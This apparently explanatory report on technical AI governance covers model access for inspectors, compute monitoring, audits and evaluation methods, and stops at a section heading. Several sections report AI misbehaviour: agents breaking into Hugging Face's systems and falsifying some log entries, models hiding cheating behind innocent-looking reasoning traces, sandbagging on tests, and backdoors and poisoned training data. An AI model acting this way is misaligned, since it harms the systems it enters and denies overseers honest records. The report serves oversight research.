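# Technical Research for AI Governance: Access to Models and the Monitoring of Computing Power

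## What technical governance research is

Technical governance research, also known as technical AI governance, is the study of the technical questions that decisions about governing artificial intelligence depend on, and the development of tools that make those decisions enforceable. Its subjects include what an outside tester can learn about an AI model, how to measure the computing power behind it, and how to check a developer's claims.

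Regulators in the European Union have to decide how much of a company's model to inspect. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to run its own evaluations of general-purpose AI models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which summarises the relevant part of the EU's AI Act, adds that the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or by other technical means, including source code. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel other software uses to send a model questions and receive its answers. An implementing regulation covering the technical means by which companies must grant this access entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to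 the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. An inspector with only an API sees roughly what a paying customer sees. Having the model's files would let the inspector do far more, but it would also let anyone who stole them from the inspector do far more. Before choosing, a regulator needs to know whether the extra access would change the inspector's verdict, which is a question of fact.

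The other decision concerns limits on training. If governments agreed to restrict the training of very powerful models, they would need to know whether a given data centre was training one or doing something harmless, such as simulating physics or running an existing model. Reading what the chips are processing would show this, but it would also expose the company's data. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari instead built a program that uses a chip's memory use and power consumption to infer whether the chip is training a model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of recent workshop papers describes their work. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a stake in the result because it proposes an international agreement to restrict training. If such a program works, even when an operator disguises the training, negotiators can write a limit that they could not otherwise enforce.

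### Models, chips and kinds of access

A language model is mostly a very large collection of learned numbers, called weights. It breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic that use the weights. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The intermediate results of the arithmetic, called activations, change with every input.

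The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Token i has probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is its logit and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If there were only three candidates, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software then usually draws one token according to these probabilities. The reply shows only which token was drawn, but someone who sees the logits learns from the same query that another token had a 24 per cent chance. This matters a good deal if the likely token begins a refusal and the other begins a recipe for a poison.

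Developers find the weights by training. The model predicts the next token of some existing text, and a formula, the loss, measures how wrong the prediction was. The chips then compute the gradient: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. In the simplest version of the method, every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

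where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to give it a skill or a habit of refusing certain requests; the same procedure can also remove the refusals. Inference is the running of the finished model, with no gradients and no change to the weights.

Both training and inference run on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications at once. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, connects thousands of these chips, which have to keep exchanging results as the weights change. Unlike inference, training also has to keep activations in memory until it has used them to compute the gradients. Such differences show up in a chip's use of memory and electricity, and Rahman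 and Tajdari's program depends on them.

Researchers describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a view of some internals, such as the logits. White-box access gives full use of the internals, so the tester can read the weights and activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model. These categories are ranges on a continuum, and some arrangements fit them badly. For instance, a company can offer fine-tuning through an API, which lets customers change weights they never see.

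### Definition and functions

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The paper uses "governance" to mean the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, so the term covers a company's internal rules as well as laws and treaties. It lists three functions of the research: identifying where governance needs to act, informing the choice between possible actions, and enhancing the options by supplying means of enforcement or compliance.

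Their example of identifying is someone who follows the technical progress of AI video generators. That person can predict more accurately how serious a problem convincing fake videos will become, and can tell a government to prepare.

Watermarking shows why technical research needs to inform policy. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated content that people do not notice but a detection program can find. In the talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall recalled that watermarking had been "a massive thing in policymaking circles" a couple of years earlier, while researchers could not say whether a watermark would survive someone determined to remove it. Rewording may be enough to remove one from text. Reuel and colleagues judged that the detection tools of the time could not meet the requirements that several regulations were setting, including Article 50 of the AI Act. The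 Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security reported that machine-made content must now carry machine-readable marks, and that companies that ignore the obligations risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company can comply by attaching a mark, but whether the mark is still readable after a hostile user edits the file is a technical matter that fines do not change.

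Decision-makers often lack more basic information than this. Bucknall showed average scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that rates what developers publish about their models. Developers scored 89 per cent for reporting what their systems can do, 47 per cent for risks, 31 per cent for measures against those risks and 15 per cent for effects on society. He suggested that developers may have scored low on the last category partly because they have no good way of measuring those effects, and not only because of secrecy.

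Reuel and colleagues give testing with black-box access as an example of the enhancing function. A law may require an independent audit of a model, but the requirement achieves little if auditors have only an API and no reliable way to test the model through it. Better black-box methods would make the law more effective without changing its text.

### The grid of capacities and targets

Reuel and colleagues arrange the field's open problems on a grid. One side lists six capacities, the things that someone governing AI might need to be able to do:

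- assessment, which is the evaluation of systems and their effects on society;
- access to systems and to information about them, at an acceptable cost to privacy;
- verification of claims about how a system was made or how it behaves;
- security against unauthorised access, use or tampering;
- operationalisation, the translation of legal and ethical aims into concrete technical procedures;
- ecosystem monitoring, which follows the development of AI as a whole.

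The other side lists the four targets the capacities apply to: data, compute (computing power and the hardware that provides it), models and algorithms, and deployment (the real-world use of finished systems). Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring span all four targets, so they are not divided by target. Pairing each of the other four capacities with each target gives sixteen cells, and the table below shows one problem from each.

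| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding harmful or unlawful material in training data | Telling what kind of computation chips are doing | Making evaluations reliable | Measuring effects on society |
| Access | Letting outsiders examine datasets without breaching privacy | Providing researchers with computing power | Giving third parties access to models | Opening records of use to researchers |
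| Verification | Checking which data a model learned from | Checking what a data centre computed | Checking claimed properties of a model | Making the results of audits checkable |
| Security | Preventing the extraction of training data | Making chips resistant to tampering | Preventing the theft of models | Detecting attacks on systems in use |

The EU's decision about inspection falls in the cell for access to models. Reuel and colleagues list as an open question how much research each level of access between black-box and white-box allows, and how much each level adds to the risk of theft or misuse.

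A limit on training falls under compute, in the rows for assessment and verification. Reuel and colleagues' distinction between the two is easiest to see with data. Working out what a model was trained on is assessment, while checking a claim that it was trained on a particular dataset is verification. In a data centre, assessment means inferring from indirect signals what the chips are doing, as Rahman and Tajdari's program does. In verification, the operator states what the chips did, for example that they spent March on climate simulation, and an inspector checks evidence for that claim. The inspector's task is narrower than in assessment, but it requires an operator who will make the claim and produce the evidence.

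Reuel and colleagues do not claim that the grid is complete or that its capacities are separate. They take no position on whether governments should adopt any of these measures, describe many of the tools as hypothetical, and warn against relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values. Some of the aims can conflict, such as giving broad access to a model and keeping it secure. The tools can also be misused. For example, hardware that reveals a secret training run could also let a government watch people who use their chips lawfully.

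### How it differs from alignment research and from policy work

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and AI safety research more broadly tries to make those systems less dangerous. Both change the system. Technical governance research, as Reuel and colleagues define it, does not aim to improve a system's safety directly. For example, training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is safety work, while working out how a regulator can confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed testing is governance work.

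The field's border is not sharp. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their chapter on security could be considered safety research. Soder and Wei, in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, use almost the same definition but list "safeguards" among their examples, which would include much of what Reuel and colleagues leave out. A count of the field's papers or people therefore depends on where one draws the border.

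Legal and political research on AI asks who should have authority over the technology, what they should require of it, and how states and companies will respond. Reuel and colleagues cite a 2018 agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that dealt mainly with lost jobs, inequality, shifts in national power and the danger of a race between developers. This research and technical research depend on each other. Bucknall gives the example of a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Technical experts can propose several ways of counting compute, each of which brings different models under the rule. Policymakers then have to say which result they wanted, such as a rule that covers only a handful of models, and the experts revise the counting method.

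The essay *Building technology to drive AI governance* makes a stronger claim for the field, arguing that technical people can change what regulation is possible by building measuring instruments. In the view of its writer, who works at Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for evaluating AI, this work avoids the commercial pressure on safety work inside companies and lets technical people keep the main advantage they would give up by going into politics. For example, oil and gas operations leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space, after which the EU moved to require satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels.

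The essay argues from successes and was written by someone who works in the field. It also includes one way in which the analogy fails. Carbon dioxide was an obvious choice to measure because scientists understood how it leads to warming, but the right quantity to measure for AI is less obvious. Still, the narrower point holds for both decisions described above. A regulator cannot enforce a limit on training without some way to detect that training has taken place.

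### Origins

Engineers worked on parts of technical governance research before anyone treated it as a field. In a 2022 essay, Mauricio Baker described it as a distinct line of work for technically skilled readers who thought they had to choose between alignment research and non-technical policy work. By his definition, the work had to draw heavily on technical expertise and do good mainly by making governance measures more likely to succeed. His examples included devices on chips that count computations, information security, forecasting and technical standards. He cited one expert's estimate that the equivalent of 8 to 15 people were doing such work full time with a focus on especially large-scale risks. Baker now studies the oversight of AI hardware at Oxford and the research organisation RAND, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mauricio Baker* page.

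In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what access to models outside researchers need and found that existing APIs lacked the depth and flexibility to provide much of it. The same year, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. The developer saves fingerprints of the weights during training and a record of the run, and an inspector later uses a neutral group of computers to test whether the recorded run produces those weights. Reuel and more than thirty co-authors, including Baker and Trager, build on both papers.

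Governments had meanwhile begun to write rules. In *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues listed a series of them from October 2022 to December 2023, including Chinese measures on generated content, a US executive order and the political agreement on the AI Act. They argued that implementing such proposals would require targeted research and closer collaboration between researchers and policymakers.

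The field got a regular meeting in 2025, when Bucknall, Soder and colleagues (2025) held the first *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* on 19 July in Vancouver, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main academic conferences on AI. The European policy institute interface, where Soder works, explained in its announcement, *Technical infrastructure for AI oversight*, that the workshop was needed because policies existed on paper but both regulators and companies often lacked the technical tools to carry them out. Soder and Wei proposed the second workshop, for ICML in Seoul in July 2026, because researchers still had no consistent venue of their own. MIRI alone had six papers there, five of them about distributed training, restrictions on research, or checks on what chips are doing.

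Policymakers have also begun to pay attention. A conference in Washington in March 2026 brought together over 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), an account by the organiser, the research group FAR.AI. Participants in many sessions complained that evaluations, standards and safety frameworks were falling behind policymakers' demands.

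## Which forms of access different research needs

A tester can find out whether a model will give instructions for making a poison by asking it many times and reading the replies. To find out which part of the model produces a refusal, a researcher has to examine and change the model's internals. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) divided access into five categories, tallied the categories used in published safety papers, and asked researchers what access they lacked.

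### Five categories of access

The categories of access are sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying and "meta", which covers information about the model and related materials. They apply to language models built on the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, and only partly to other kinds of system.

Sampling means sending a model prompts and collecting its replies. Researchers need to automate it, because rare behaviour shows up only in large numbers of replies. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it, and needs about three thousand for a 95 per cent chance. A researcher who can see the logits can calculate the probability of a particular reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, even if the model never produces that reply during the test.

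Some interfaces also let the researcher control how the software draws each token. The most familiar setting is the temperature, T, which divides each logit zᵢ before the probabilities are calculated. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, the least likely token has a probability of 9 per cent at a temperature of 1, under 2 per cent at 0.5 and about 19 per cent at 2. A test at a low temperature can therefore miss replies that users would see fairly often at a higher temperature.

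In supervised fine-tuning, the basic form, the researcher's examples pair inputs with the desired outputs. Bucknall and Trager list two more flexible forms separately. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The other is fine-tuning with a loss function of the researcher's own, for instance

L = L_examples + λ · L_penalty,

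where the penalty might rise with the toxicity of the text and λ sets how heavily it counts. Alignment researchers use fine-tuning to test whether a training method makes a model more honest or less harmful. Evaluators use it to look for abilities that a model picked up in its original training but does not show when asked.

Inspecting a model means reading its weights, activations, gradients, or the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. A common technique is to train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether the statement the model is processing is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it.

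To find out whether it does, the researcher has to modify the model's internals while it runs. In an ablation, the researcher sets part of the model to zero, or to its average value, and observes how the output changes. In patching, the researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Norway and the other for the capital of Japan. If copying a single component's activations from the Norway run into the Japan run changes the answer from Tokyo to Oslo, that component carries the identity of the country. Neither technique requires the researcher to see the values involved. An interface could run an ablation without revealing the values it replaced, or train a probe without displaying the activations.

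The "meta" category includes the training data, facts about the model's design and training, and snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. It also includes model families, which are sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size. Researchers can compare models of different sizes to find the size at which an ability appears, or compare snapshots to find the stage of training at which it appears. Access to the training data can be very narrow, such as permission to ask whether the data included a given sentence.

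Companies sold little of this access when Bucknall and Trager checked the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2023. All three offered automated sampling with some control over the settings. Only OpenAI showed token probabilities, for the five most likely tokens, and only OpenAI offered fine-tuning as standard, on its older GPT-3 models. None let customers inspect or modify a model's internals.

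### The 2023 study of papers and researchers

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers to see what forms of access researchers used in practice. Thirty were relevant safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research or Conjecture, and the other 36 were relevant papers that cited them. The table shows how the researchers in each group accessed the models they studied. Each paper appears twice, once under research area and once under affiliation.

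| | Own organisation's model | API only | Open-source model | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Research area* | | | | | |
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| *Affiliation* | | | | | |
| Private firm | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| Academia | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Collaboration | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
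| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of the 44 papers on alignment and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) relied on an API alone, while five of the six API-only papers were evaluations. Almost all the papers involved sampling. Nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers also used fine-tuning. Inspecting and modifying model internals, especially activations, was most common in the interpretability papers. Researchers studying robustness, a model's resilience to attacks and unfamiliar inputs, tended to examine logits and use fine-tuning.

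In the 12 interviews, seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. One said that a project about how fine-tuning changes behaviour could not go ahead without a practical way to fine-tune. For interpretability, one researcher said, "you'd need everything". Researchers who worked on evaluation were less constrained, since they could still learn a good deal from inputs and outputs. However, a PhD student complained about the cost of buying enough replies for statistical significance.

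Full access to a weaker model was not always a substitute for access to a stronger one. Seven of the twelve interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in large models. One wanted to study how a model keeps track of a statement such as "let X denote sunflowers". GPT-4 managed this easily, but the downloadable models of the time struggled, and the researcher doubted that it was worth looking for the mechanism in a model that could barely do the task. But interviewees also thought that interpretability methods were too immature to yield much on the largest models. Bucknall and Trager left access to internals out of the research interface they recommended, partly for that reason and partly because internals are sensitive.

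The main finding, that needs differ widely by research area, is probably sound, since the differences are large and follow from what each kind of work involves. The numbers are much less reliable, because the sample included only seven robustness papers and no interviewee worked mainly on robustness. The search also began with company publications, and more than half of the final papers came from private firms, whose staff had direct access to their own models.

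Another problem with counting papers is that it measures the access researchers used rather than the access they needed. A company researcher may have read the activations because they were available, when sampling would have been enough. An academic who could not get the gradients had to write a paper without them or not write one. The count can therefore overstate the needs of some projects and understate those of others, and the interviews correct for this only a little.

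The collection also stopped in the first week of April 2023, before companies sold models that write out long chains of reasoning. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, advised treating such taxonomies as provisional, because new models may allow new kinds of access. They wrote that evidence about the benefits and risks of different kinds of access was generally lacking, with the 2023 study among a few exceptions.

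### Reasoning traces, unsafeguarded versions and checkpoints

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that reading the trace helps an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused or held back. Paying customers often cannot read the full trace. OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries of their traces, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), and a summary can omit details that an evaluator needs.

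A trace is only text the model has produced. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates three questions: whether the company discloses the trace, whether the trace reflects what drove the answer (faithfulness), and whether a reader can detect a particular behaviour from it (monitorability). A trace can help catch misconduct even if it doesn't accurately describe the computation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models often reach correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems through invalid written steps, especially on harder problems, even though nothing in the experiment gave them a reason to hide anything. A researcher who wants to know how a model reached its answer therefore also needs access to the model's internals.

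How a company trained a model also affects how useful its traces are to evaluators. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 experiment in which models penalised for bad reasoning in their traces still cheated but wrote innocent-looking traces. An evaluator who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell such a model from one that behaves well. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists as an open question which kinds of training pressure make traces less useful for oversight. To study this on a frontier model, an outsider would want checkpoints from before and after the relevant training. The 2023 taxonomy already included checkpoints, mainly for studying how abilities develop, but the spread of reasoning models has given evaluators a use for them too.

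Safeguards can also make test results hard to interpret. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, separate programs that block harmful inputs or outputs. If a model scores badly on a test of weapons knowledge, it may lack the knowledge, or the safeguards may have worked. Evaluators can tell which by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has no trained refusals, with the classifiers switched off. Charnock and colleagues say this gives a better idea of the upper limit of a dangerous ability. Comparing the results with those for the released version shows how much protection the safeguards add.

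Charnock and colleagues class the questioning of a helpful-only model as black-box access because the tester sees only text. This access is still more sensitive than a customer's account. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, ranks the information it holds by sensitivity and places credentials for hidden reasoning, unreleased models or models without production safeguards one level above credentials for public models.

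### Investigation after an incident

The 2023 taxonomy does not include deployment logs, the records of what a system received and did in real use. Someone investigating an actual harm needs these logs, even though an evaluator testing a model before release does not. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, show why with a hypothetical case. A financial firm uses another company's model as an assistant that retrieves documents and can execute transactions. The assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampering with its training data, a document planted for it to retrieve, instructions hidden in its input, a model update or a weakness in the checks on transactions.

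The firm has the prompts, the documents and the assistant's activity records. It can find that replaying the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and confirm that the transaction checks ran as configured. The company that made the model has the weights and the fine-tuning data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator who has only the outputs can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but cannot tell whether the model or the inputs caused it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the firm's conclusions as medium confidence, the model maker's as high and the regulator's as low. They made up the case, so the grades only illustrate their argument. They also describe their procedure for investigators as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a collection of real investigations.

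Much of this evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it by how soon it is lost, so that investigators know what to collect first. Activations in a chip's memory may vanish within a single request. The full text the model received, including its standing instructions and any retrieved documents, usually survives only if someone was already logging it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they normally stay with the developer, out of reach of the people who first notice the harm. Access to logs must therefore be arranged before anything goes wrong.

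Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the firm has grey-box access, meaning that it has logs and other deployment records but not the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues use the same term for limited access to internals, such as activations or token probabilities. By their definition, the firm has black-box access and good records. A tester who receives token probabilities but no logs has grey-box access by their definition, but something close to black-box access by Dehghantanha and Homayoun's forensic definition. The definitions of white-box access also differ, because the forensic one includes the training data, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately as information about the model. A law or contract that promised "grey-box access" without defining it could leave investigators without the records they need, so it would be safer to list the items to be provided.

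In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI in August investigating the incident. They received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, along with the messages the agents had sent one another. They also had permission to run an unusually large volume of queries to analyse the transcripts. From these records they could reconstruct how the agents had coordinated and what reasons they had written down.

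In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some of the actions recorded in the logs, though only on a small scale. When the system under investigation can alter its own records, an investigator needs another record to compare them with. The agreement also excluded earlier incidents during training and allowed OpenAI to redact non-public information from the published account.

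The logs help to establish what the agents did, but explaining why they were disposed to do it requires access to the models and the history of their training. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants investigators to be able to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also be able to search the training data with automated classifiers to find out how often similar incidents occurred in training. An even more thorough investigation would repeat training without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour still appeared.

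### Version stability and information about training

In the invented financial case, the regulator learns that the developer has updated the model since the incident, so any test it runs now is on a different model from the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved material that produced it. Without it, the regulator has to take the developer's word that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

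Ordinary research has the same problem. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that during a group project "the model changes halfway through and you're not told". *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, still warns that companies update and retire commercial models without notice, so others may be unable to reproduce research done through an API. Access to internals would not solve this. If a researcher locates the component responsible for a refusal in one version of a model and the company then retrains the model, nobody else can check the finding. Stable access also protects against selective reporting because, as Charnock and colleagues note, outsiders can repeat an evaluation on the same model and see whether the developer published only its best runs.

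Eight of the twelve researchers in the 2023 study said they lacked important information about the models they used. One gave the example of a model that says it does not want to be shut down. A researcher who cannot see the fine-tuning data does not know whether it contained such statements or whether this is a worrying habit that emerged from training on something else. Similarly, a model may score well on a test because it has memorised the answers, and an outsider cannot rule this out without some way to check whether the questions were in the training data.

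Bucknall and Trager also found published work that had suffered from missing information about models. A 2022 essay attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human ratings, but its author later learned from several sources that the model had not undergone it. Another paper left out a comparison between OpenAI's InstructGPT and GPT-3 because the researchers could not determine whether instruction training was the only difference between them. A few sentences from OpenAI would have helped both projects more than a copy of the weights. Such facts can be commercially sensitive, so Bucknall and Trager suggest giving them only to trusted researchers who agree not to pass them on, though this may restrict what those researchers can publish.

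### Minimum access for each kind of research

The table combines the 2023 study's findings with the needs later work identified. "Minimum" means enough access to do some useful work of that kind.

| Type of research | Question | Minimum access | What many projects also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | What does the model do? | Automated sampling from a known, fixed version | Reasoning traces, a version without safeguards, fine-tuning |
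| Robustness | What makes it fail? | Automated sampling, preferably with logits | Gradients and fine-tuning |
| Alignment training | Does a training method improve its behaviour? | Supervised fine-tuning, with details of the procedure | Reinforcement learning, custom loss functions, model families, checkpoints |
| Interpretability | How does it produce its outputs? | Reading and modifying activations in a model that has the ability under study | Weights, gradients, checkpoints |
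| Investigation after an incident | What happened, and why? | Logs of inputs and actions, and the identity of the version in use | The same model to run, its weights and training data, interviews with staff |

The robustness row is the least certain. Bucknall and Trager concluded from seven papers that robustness research depends heavily on fine-tuning and gradients, but a researcher can also attack a model just by trying many prompts. The incidents row is based on an untested framework and one short investigation.

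Each row of the table does not necessarily include the access in the row above. Kembery and colleagues warn that talk of a "spectrum of access" can suggest that usefulness rises steadily with depth. The weights of the financial firm's assistant, for example, contain no record of which document it retrieved on the day of the transaction. A company also cannot safely use such a table to decide in advance who deserves access. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that selecting researchers by priority areas may exclude useful work that nobody foresaw, and that matching research to the access it needs requires more study.

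## What deeper access changes in the findings

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only a model's outputs are likely to miss serious problems. Several groups have since hidden a behaviour or an ability in a model and compared how well different methods uncovered it. Fine-tuning made the clearest difference, while reading the model's activations often helped less than asking better questions.

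### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues note that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Guesses tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs cause, such as backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when a particular signal appears in the input.

The choice of inputs also affects the auditor's conclusions. A model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the flaw. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because its explanation often does not reflect how it produced the answer.

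With access to gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful output, instead of relying on trial and error. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that the developer tried to remove. Activations can also provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect cases in which it doesn't pander. If the auditor also can't find a classifier that predicts from the activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's stated politics. This is stronger evidence, though the classifiers the auditor tried may simply be poor.

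Auditors also need some information from outside the model. Casper and colleagues call access to code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests "outside-the-box" access. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Knowing what the developer has already tested also lets an auditor concentrate on testing other things.

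Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that more thorough audits need deeper access. The first conclusion is hard to dispute, because readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing what the auditor was able to examine. To support the second, they mostly compare the techniques that each level of access allows, but having another technique available may not change an audit's verdict. They also acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts developed with the gradients of a different, openly available model. Auditors can therefore sometimes benefit from gradients without the developer's help.

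### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability p each time someone uses a model, and a tester makes n independent queries without seeing it. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the p for which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If a tester runs 10,000 queries and none produces the behaviour being tested for, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the behaviour's rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would still produce 300,000 instances. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion queries without an instance.

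Even this limit holds only if the test queries resemble real use. If a model gives dishonest advice only about one company, and none of the 10,000 queries mentions that company, the test cannot detect the dishonesty. A tester can ask more questions about suspicious subjects, but the results then no longer estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

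A tester who can see the logits does not have to keep sampling until a rare reply appears, but still has to think of the right prompt and reply.

### Fine-tuning

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by further training, called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge was really gone. They worked with 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and used eight unlearning methods to suppress potentially harmful biological knowledge. They tried to recover it with five methods that only changed the prompt and six that altered the model's activations or weights.

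The original model answered 70 per cent of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly. The table shows the scores for four of the unlearning methods.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | With the best prompt-based method | With the best method that altered the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
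| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor limited to prompts would probably have reported that Representation Rerouting worked, while one who could alter the model would have found most of the knowledge still there. The fine-tuning took little training, at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted fine-tuning best, but it left the model with poor fluency.

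On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt-based method. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt-based method that it had withheld from the defending researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Some of the gain may have been new learning, because the fine-tuning text came from biology papers, but a single training step seems too little to teach a model the subject.

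Whether the higher score should change a regulator's verdict depends on how the developer releases the model. If anyone can download the weights, or customers can fine-tune them, 66 per cent is a realistic estimate of what a determined user could recover. For a model behind a closed interface, the best prompts in the experiment recovered almost nothing from the rerouted version. In that case the higher score is a warning that someone may yet find better prompts, and Che and colleagues recommend it as a cautious estimate. They tested versions of only one small model, so the gap may differ for other models.

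Fine-tuning can also expose sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. The first team prepared five models, training two to underperform on some tests and giving some of the five harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. The second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperformers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

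| Model | True state | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging, before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Before they could train the models, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only one fit for deployment. Training Cedar on a single correct worked answer raised its scores sharply, which showed that it had been performing below its ability. The same technique made the auditors less suspicious of Maple, but they also abandoned their correct verdict on Oak. They therefore improved only from one correct verdict out of five to two, which was still worse than chance.

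In later analysis, training on a single demonstration from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to a regulator who only wants to know how capable a model is, because the score after training measures that regardless of why the earlier score was lower.

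### Reading the internals

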